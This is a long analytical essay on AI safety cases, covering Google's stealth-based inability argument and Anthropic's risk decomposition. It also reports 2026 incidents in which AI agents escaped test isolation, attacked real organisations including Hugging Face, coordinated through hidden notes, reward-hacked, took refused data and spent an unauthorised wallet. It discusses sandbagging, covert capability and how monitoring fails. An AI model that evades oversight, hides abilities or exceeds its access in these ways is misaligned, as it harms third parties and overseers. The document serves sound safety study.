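Barrett and colleagues' most concrete challenge was to the theory that causing severe harm requires covert skill. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. Neither event involved covert skill. Barrett and colleagues attribute the harm to access to a privileged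 system and the failure of ordinary controls.

Google's safety case is about deliberate, covert harm, but its premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" makes no exception for mistakes, so accidents refute it as written. The top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is just as broad. The reviewers understood that Google had chosen this wording on purpose because it believed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

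The narrower claim, that severe harm *through scheming* requires top human-level stealth, is harder to refute with examples of accidents. They are still relevant, because a person who approves a change sees the change and not the motive behind it, so a harmful change that can get through by mistake can presumably get through on purpose. But an accident is usually a single event, and people start to repair the damage once they notice it. A schemer that wants lasting influence has to stay unnoticed for much longer, which takes more skill. Whether the accidents caused severe harm is also disputed. Barrett and colleagues set their minimum for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Google had elsewhere reserved the term for incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and arguably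 neither accident qualifies.

The review's appendix mentions a better counterexample only briefly. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, a fairly junior trader who had concealed them for months. His deception was deliberate and covert, and the loss was well above the reviewers' minimum. Google could reply that anyone who deceives a large bank for so long must have top human-level stealth. But that would define the term as whatever stealth the deception required, so no test could show in advance that a model lacked it.

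Google's threshold had little support to begin with, and the examples weaken it further, although they don't prove that a clumsy model could cause a catastrophe. The published argument labels its evidence for the premise about employees as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of reasoning. Google cited two works as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses ways a model could go wrong without it.

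The reviewers then graded the test evidence for each claim by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They gave no numbers because the judgements were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
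| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests reflect the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak | Weak |

The results are therefore fairly good evidence about the tests and poor evidence about the world. One reason is that the eleven tests of situational awareness are less varied than they seem. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model without the ability fails a given test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 40% of the time. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 2.4. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by more than 13,000. Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests, and three failures would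 multiply the odds by about 13. (These rates are invented, and Google's models did not fail every test.)

Another reason is that a model may understand its situation well but fail a test because it gives up too early or handles the tools badly. That weakness may limit the damage it can do for now. But it is one of the weaknesses that developers are most eager to fix, and once they do, the model could start to act on what it already understood. Google also tested models mostly in isolation and in single sessions, whereas a model in real use may have memory, tools and information from its surroundings.

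Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that Google had not shown the model to be safe. In the first, they argue that the test results are not enough to support Google's conclusion. They give six reasons and consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. For instance, Google took no measures against sandbagging and never argued that behavioural tests are an adequate kind of evidence for such a serious claim. They also say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside. This objection applies to every safety case for a high-stakes system that rests on behavioural tests alone, and the team rejects all such cases.

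The second counter-case is about human oversight. Google never specified who would review the model's work or how quickly they could step in. Models can produce more than people can check, many copies can share the same flaw, and the people checking get tired and come to trust the model. Much of this repeats Google's own caveats, but the reviewers add that the stealth threshold depends on oversight, so these doubts challenge the theory itself and better test results would not resolve them.

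In the third counter-case, the team objects that Google offered evidence only about the product. The company might update the model after testing it, the testing software might be faulty, managers might weaken oversight under commercial pressure, and staff might lack the skills for safety work. The CrowdStrike outage fits here better than as a counterexample to the stealth theory, since the company caused it by updating a product already in use. Answering this counter-case requires far more than an inability argument can provide, but the demand is fair if a company intends to base a deployment decision on that argument alone.

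Google continued to make inability claims in 2026. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the critical capability levels (CCLs) for both automating and accelerating AI research as "CCL not reached". This inability claim covers only one domain and does not show whether the theory about stealth and situational awareness still holds. Other evidence suggests that models have moved closer to that danger. By early 2026, METR (2026) thought that the agents in use inside AI companies, including Google, could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves but could not keep a large one hidden.

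### Why capability assumptions expire

Four months is a very short time for a safety case to last. AI developers are trying to improve many of the abilities that Google's argument assumes its models lack, whereas engineers at a chemical plant are not trying to make its hazards worse. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and that stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want. Deception requires understanding what other people think, which also helps a chatbot hold a conversation. They conclude that a safety case like Google's should state what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds.

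Tests also stop providing evidence of inability once they are saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the results can no longer tell models apart or rule anything out. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported, so METR treated estimates above that length as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Once a test is saturated, the developer needs either a harder test or a different argument. Saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since passing a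 proxy task is not the same as being able to do the real thing.

A model can also understate its abilities, by sandbagging or because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical in 2024, but by 2026 it had become a practical concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that such evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

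The report's first claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to what Google claimed about stealth. In its April update, Anthropic had already accepted that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the update considered, and argued that the model would probably not try. But good behaviour is convincing evidence only if the model couldn't fake it, so the argument still depends on a claim of inability, even where a developer no longer claims that the model is too weak to do damage. This claim is hard to test, because a model with strong covert abilities is the kind most likely to hide them from testers.

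Experience with earlier models can help support the claim that a new model has no dangerous hidden aim, since none of the earlier models showed signs of one after release. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it had before, because the model was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs.

Anthropic's arguments about automated research show how quickly such a premise can go out of date. In February 2026, the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated by then, so it relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model.

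In its original review of the same argument, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially before that point. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for judging a model already in use, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

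The August report covered stronger models. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had just rewritten its threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the version in force since July, a model meets the threshold when two conditions hold. AI capabilities must be advancing, or be about to advance, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution, rather than something like extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause.

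No proxy task can settle whether a company has reached that threshold. METR had to study the company itself, with access to internal data and staff. Its best estimate was that progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because that range extends well above and below two, even an investigation with unusual access could not settle whether the company had reached the threshold. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

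Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. It adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

A company sets an early-warning threshold to notice a danger before it is severe, so METR could consistently believe that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold and that the risk was low. But METR published its doubt on 5 November about models that Anthropic already had on 15 July. This delay of almost four months is about as long as Google had expected its safety case to last.

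## Claims that every route to harm has been considered

METR and Anthropic may disagree about how close AI models are to automating AI research, but both listed it as a danger. Dangers that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. Most safety cases address them with a completeness claim, the premise that nothing relevant is missing. These claims take two easily confused forms.

An enumeration lists possibilities. The coding company's engineers might list three ways the model could bring down the payment system: it hides a fault on purpose, it makes an honest mistake that the reader misses, or it deletes files that the system needs. This list is complete only if the engineers forgot nothing, and reading it won't reveal what they forgot. A partition divides all the possibilities into classes so that each falls into exactly one, such as "outages caused by a code change" and "all other outages".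 It is complete by logic, regardless of what the engineers know about software.

People often build a partition by taking an enumeration and adding a class for everything else. If the company counts each outage under one cause:

P(outage) = P(hidden fault) + P(honest mistake) + P(deleted files) + P(any other route)

This equation is indisputable, but the company's trials and workshops provide evidence mainly about the first three terms. If each of those is 1 in 10,000 and the company reports a total of 3 in 10,000, it has assumed that the last term is zero. If it instead calls the last term "low", it needs a reason beyond having studied the other three. The formula that splits a risk by whether the threat model is right has the same leftover class, labelled "not A".

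Adding the leftover class is still worthwhile because a reviewer can then ask how large it is. But a partition is complete only for the thing it divides. The one above divides outages, so it doesn't cover leaks of customer records.

### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of serious accidents at nuclear power plants. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts from a failed system and works back to the component failures that could explain it. The branches of an event tree are close to a partition, because a pump either delivers enough water or it doesn't,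 but the list of events that the trees start from is an enumeration.

In 1978 a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. The group thought well of the method but held that event trees and fault trees cannot, even in principle, be mathematically complete. It considered it more important how closely analysts approach completeness, and whether they can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had understated their uncertainty.

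The Commission's later guidance calls this problem "completeness uncertainty" and separates it from uncertainty about a model's numbers and about its structure. The term covers risks that analysts know about but left out, and risks that nobody has thought of. Analysts can often put a rough upper limit on a risk they know about, but they have nothing specific to calculate with when nobody has thought of the risk.

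The Lewis group's standard is fair to apply to AI because a developer can meet it without proving that its list is complete, which would be impossible. The developer should still give some reason to think that the missing entries add little to the risk.

### How Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an unusually explicit completeness claim in its section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which covers the risk that models will use their access to an organisation's systems to cause catastrophic harm. The section mainly discusses Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model that the company calls Model 2, both as they stood on 15 July.

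Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected, after safeguards, from these models' "misaligned computations". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

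The company splits this total into three parts. The first is misalignment that emerges naturally and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, which fall into four categories: undermining safety research, influencing future models, operating outside the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments. The second is harm through any unlisted pathway. The third is misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineered. The list of eight pathways is an enumeration, and adding the class for unlisted pathways makes it a partition.

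Anthropic then subdivides the risk from the listed pathways. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough that training and testing could miss it. In each case the risk is the chance that the misalignment occurs, times the harm to expect if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Seven of the report's eight numbered claims fill in this scheme:

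| Part of the risk | What Anthropic claims | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed pathways, known misalignment | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | 2 and 5 |
| Listed pathways, unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe | 3 and 6 |
| Listed pathways, unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | 4 and 5 |
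| Unlisted pathways | "Threat modeling is sufficient" | 7 |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Risk is low | 8 |

Mowshowitz calls several of these steps accounting identities, which are true but useful only if someone can measure their terms. He also points out that the threat model excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes", and focuses on intentional harm rather than damage a model does incidentally while pursuing another goal.

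Anthropic had counted more kinds of harm in its February report, where it wrote that a model might alter the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals" and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. The February rating therefore included catastrophic honest mistakes, while the August total excludes them, as does its class for unlisted pathways. There may be good reasons to assess mistakes separately, since they call for different safeguards, but any comparison of the two ratings has to allow for the narrower range of harms in the later one.

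### The argument for Claim 7

Anthropic devotes about two pages of the 186-page report to Claim 7, compared with nine to Claim 1. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, and these eight pathways are the ones they found.
2. For each of the eight, there is a strong case that the harm is unlikely, or that Anthropic would notice it and prevent the worst.
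3. The pathways that the staff missed add up to little risk.
4. So the risk from unlisted pathways is low.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly the effort put into listing pathways. The February report also contained the same eight pathways, followed by about a page headed "Other pathways", but this consistency is weak support because a company that repeats the same exercise after six months will probably miss the same things. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had tried to extend the list and failed.

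Even a complete list of routes to harm can go out of date when a company changes how it uses or sells its models. In the system card for Mythos 5, the document published with the model's test results, Anthropic noted that "there are new pathways from which harm could arise" since it had made a related model, Fable 5, generally available.

Claims 2 to 6 supply the evidence for the second premise. Mowshowitz rejects the argument at the third premise, which connects the listed pathways to the unlisted ones. He considers the list useful and even necessary, but does not accept that ruling out these eight pathways rules out everything else. He compares the problem to testing a machine learning system, where developers hold back some examples from training to test the system on new cases. Anthropic worked out its answers with these eight pathways in mind, so good answers to them are little evidence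 of how it would handle a ninth.

This is a strong objection to any safeguard designed for a particular pathway. It is weaker against evidence that is not specific to a pathway, such as evidence that a model has no dangerous goals or can't hide what it does. Anthropic (2025) relied partly on such evidence in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. The company thought this gave significant reassurance about most of the salient pathways, but was not sufficient on its own.

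General evidence of this kind is probably the best way to meet the Lewis group's standard, because it suggests that the missing entries matter little, whatever they are. But it makes Claim 7 depend on the same premises as the claims about the listed pathways. If the model has a dangerous goal and can hide it, the risk from both listed and unlisted pathways rises. This evidence also doesn't rule out incidental harm, which a model can cause without a dangerous goal.

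A pathway missing from the list could affect more than the leftover class. Under Claim 5, Anthropic narrows irreversible harm from internal use to two of the eight pathways. As Mowshowitz reads the report, this reasoning refers back to Claim 7. If there were another irreversible pathway, that part of Claim 5 would also have a gap.

Claim 8, on deliberately engineered misalignment, rests mainly on two arguments. It would be hard to misalign a capable model on purpose without being noticed, and people with the opportunity are unlikely to want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz questions the second argument because someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse than they intended. The objection seems right to me at least in that more people might risk a catastrophe than want one.

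### How much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. It is not in the table because it does not concern any single part of the risk. The evidence comes largely from tests in which models did poorly at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing the reasoning down.

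Most of the other claims are much weaker if Anthropic's models can hide what the company is looking for. Under Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen is not catastrophic, partly because it has found no sign of anything covert. Under Claim 3, it argues that severe pervasive misalignment would have appeared in earlier models or in its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for bad behaviour and hidden aims. Its argument under Claim 4, about context-dependent misalignment, is similar but less confident.

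Claim 5 depends on Claim 1 in a slightly different way. Anthropic expects that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that staff would catch at least one attempt. Suppose staff have a 30% chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that staff miss all of ten attempts is only about 3%. But a model that can hide one attempt can probably hide the others, so needing many attempts offers little protection.

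Claim 6 is about limiting the damage from undetected, pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that if the company has failed to detect such a widespread problem, it is unlikely to have prevented the harm. Anthropic claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely".

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 had a smaller role in February, when Anthropic organised the case around four claims: what to expect from earlier models and from training, the results of the alignment assessment, the model's inability to undermine that assessment, and its limited ability to reason opaquely and act on its own. The last included limited ability at long software tasks, which no longer has its own numbered claim in August. As models became more capable, the argument came to depend more on their inability to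 hide.

### Absence of evidence as evidence

The inference from "we have seen no severe misalignment" to "there is probably little of it" can be perfectly sound. Its strength depends on how likely the company would have been to see something if the misalignment were there. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a model is severely misaligned, and let m be the chance that a severely misaligned model would still leave a clean record. If a model without severe misalignment always leaves a clean record, then:

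P(misaligned | clean record) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the probability that the model is misaligned before any checks, is 5%. A clean record lowers that probability to about 0.5% if the checks miss one misaligned model in ten, but only to about 4.5% if they miss nine in ten.

Claim 1 matters because m includes the models that can hide. In an example with invented numbers, 10% of severely misaligned models have strong covert capabilities and always leave a clean record, and checks miss 5% of the rest. Then m is 14.5%, and the probability of misalignment after a clean record is about 0.8%. More than two thirds of that probability comes from models that can hide. Even if better checks of the same kind caught all the others, the probability would still be about 0.5%. If half of severely misaligned models could hide, the same clean record would leave a probability of about 2.7%. So a clean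 record becomes weaker evidence as models get better at hiding, even if the company's checks are as good as before.

To do better, a company needs to gather evidence about a model's ability to act covertly without waiting for it to misbehave. Anthropic does this by testing whether models can act covertly when asked, although a model might deliberately underperform on these tests.

The inference can also fail when the model hides nothing, because someone still has to look in the right place. Anthropic has sometimes learned of problems late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that a first search of transcripts missed one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

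People also have to recognise warning signs when they see them. Anthropic knows that its models sometimes misbehave, and tolerates some of this because it considers the behaviour minor. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous misalignment would necessarily look different from the misbehaviour the company already tolerates. If it looked the same, the record could contain warning signs that nobody treats as warnings.

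### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the rating to "low". It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

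According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He replies that "very low" was never available, because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. The unlisted pathways also rule out "very low" if Claim 7 supports only a "low" rating for them. Two low risks might add up to more than low, but nobody can check this because the ratings have no strict definitions. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium".

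Oddly, the rating changed even though the company thought the argument behind it still held. A critic could conclude that the rating isn't based on the argument.

A kinder and probably better-supported interpretation is that Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about its own foresight. A company that has just been surprised should put more weight on the possibility that its threat model is wrong, which is what completeness uncertainty means in practice. But Anthropic gave no rule for how far a surprise should move the rating, so a reader can't tell whether moving it one step was enough.

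The models' opportunities to do harm had grown as well. In February, Anthropic described two illustrative situations. Catastrophic sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them, if models routinely did such work with very little oversight, as senior technical staff do. By August, SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic's researchers were using Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. This is a move towards the second situation, so more of the argument depends on the models' goals and on monitoring.

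### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed all three of these assessments and agreed each time that the risk was low. But its access varied widely, and by October 2026 it had little confidence in the argument.

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. METR followed up on the arguments and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times as a result. METR's agreement was based partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

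In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, both the 11 February version and the 3 March revision. It again saw an unredacted text and other non-public information. It could also draw on its own work, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from unreleased evaluations. METR accepted the overall conclusion and found the evidence generally clear, but wanted more analysis in places.

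In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

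METR's most damaging criticism was that it was not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The reasoning about clean records applies to the assessment as a whole. If Anthropic would have reached much the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its conclusion is weak evidence that this model is safe. METR could agree with the rating and still think the report did little to establish it.

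Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check the underlying evidence. In this respect METR had less to go on than a year earlier, although the models were far more capable. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The veto evidently did not prevent a critical review, but when a company holds such a right, the absence of a harsher review is not strong evidence that nobody would have written one.

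The review of the section on automated research followed in November, on better terms. METR received a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

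## AI incidents that contradicted a safety assumption

In its October review, METR could not check the evidence behind Anthropic's argument, and some of that evidence concerns simple facts, such as whether a filter is running. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each disclosed that they had been wrong about such a fact or had badly misjudged what models would do in a test. None of these incidents was catastrophic, but in most of them the harm came from a safety test.

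An assumption about a hazard can fail in three main ways. A safety case may omit the hazard, underrate its likelihood or severity, or rate it low because of a safeguard that was not actually in place. It helps to know which of these happened because they need different fixes. A longer hazard list, for example, would not make up for a missing filter.

### Filters that were not running

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with building biological weapons. The company assumed, in effect, that the filters covered everyone outside its own staff. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to models without the filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these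 people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

Outside vendors vetted these contractors. According to Anthropic, the checks at many vendors could not have stopped even the attackers in its threat model for known types of weapon, and such a person could probably have found work at a vendor. The usual reviews would not have caught any misuse either, because the setting that turned off the filters, which Anthropic had intended only for internal use, also turned off logging. A single mistake therefore disabled two apparently separate safeguards, one to prevent misuse and one to reveal it afterwards.

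Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. This is fairly reassuring about those eleven months, although Claude Sonnet 5 may have missed something.

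It is less reassuring about the risk Anthropic had been running. When the company rated that risk "very low" in February 2026, the filters had been off on these platforms for about nine months. In August it raised the February rating to "low", as Mowshowitz noticed. The change applies to weapons of known types, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The change makes sense even if nobody misused a model, since the rating describes what could have happened.

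A gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of a filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of dangerous requests come through platforms where it isn't running. About 3% of dangerous requests then get an answer, instead of the 1% that tests of the filter would suggest. A filter that blocks 99.9% would lower this only to about 2.1%. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main worry is that it may have made other mistakes like this one. He agrees, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

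### Tests that were not offline

Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests without the filters that come with its released models, to measure what a model can do. It accepts that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But in some exercises the machines had a live internet connection, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. Neither company knew about the connection.

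In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude had attacked real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In the hour or so that it was available, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
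- An internal research model broke into a third company, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic did not begin looking for such cases until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. It found all three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

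This first search covered 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic believed were all those in which Claude could have reached the internet. That claim of completeness was also false. The company had relied on an AI agent's search so that it could disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task, and nobody had noticed for about seven months.

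Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search, because Anthropic no longer had to guess which tests had been connected to the internet. But because Claude reviewed only transcripts with signs of internet access, the search can't rule out harmful behaviour that never involved the internet.

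Anthropic also revised its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had re-run the Mythos 5 case from various points while making it clearer that the environment was real, and the model's actions changed little until the evidence became unambiguous. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

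Two assumptions had therefore failed: that the tests were isolated, and that the models would behave acceptably if isolation failed. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the second problem. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and that had no intended solution within its scope. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far the newer models' results apply outside a simulation.

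Anthropic says the models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

The incidents, which Anthropic cited when it raised its misalignment rating in August, also weaken its argument that staff would catch at least one attempt by a model to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice, when it searched only after another company's disclosure prompted it to. Anthropic could answer that it monitors ordinary internal use more closely than it monitored these tests. The incidents would then weaken the argument less, but they still suggest that bad behaviour can go undetected more often than the company had assumed.

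### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that its controls balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". It had designed them to address risks including unauthorised network activity, so it had considered that a model might try to get out. But it had underestimated how capable the models would be and had not expected agents in separate runs to cooperate.

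In May, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal service that OpenAI provided for another purpose. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw signs of both behaviours. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents began reaching the internet again the next day.

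Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After further alerts on 19 July, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after the compromise began and almost eight weeks after staff had first seen agents where they should not have been.

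OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts and people investigated them, but they lacked a threat model in which the alerts looked serious. The leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the agents' notes in early July or did not see why they mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The agents were trying to find the answers to the test, a form of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI adds that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation can drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which is relevant to the risk for customers. The claim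 of rarity is less convincing, because the warning signs recurred over two months and the other organisations' tests also contained tasks that the models could not complete as intended.

OpenAI now tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction or is limited by the attention of individual people. It shut down the family of research models involved and removed the shared service from its research environment. It is less clear whether the company also changed its formal risk classification. An expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had met OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, and the threshold is vague enough to be disputed.

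*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The automated grader that scored the model's answers did not consistently treat this as a problem. In another case, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI found out in September.

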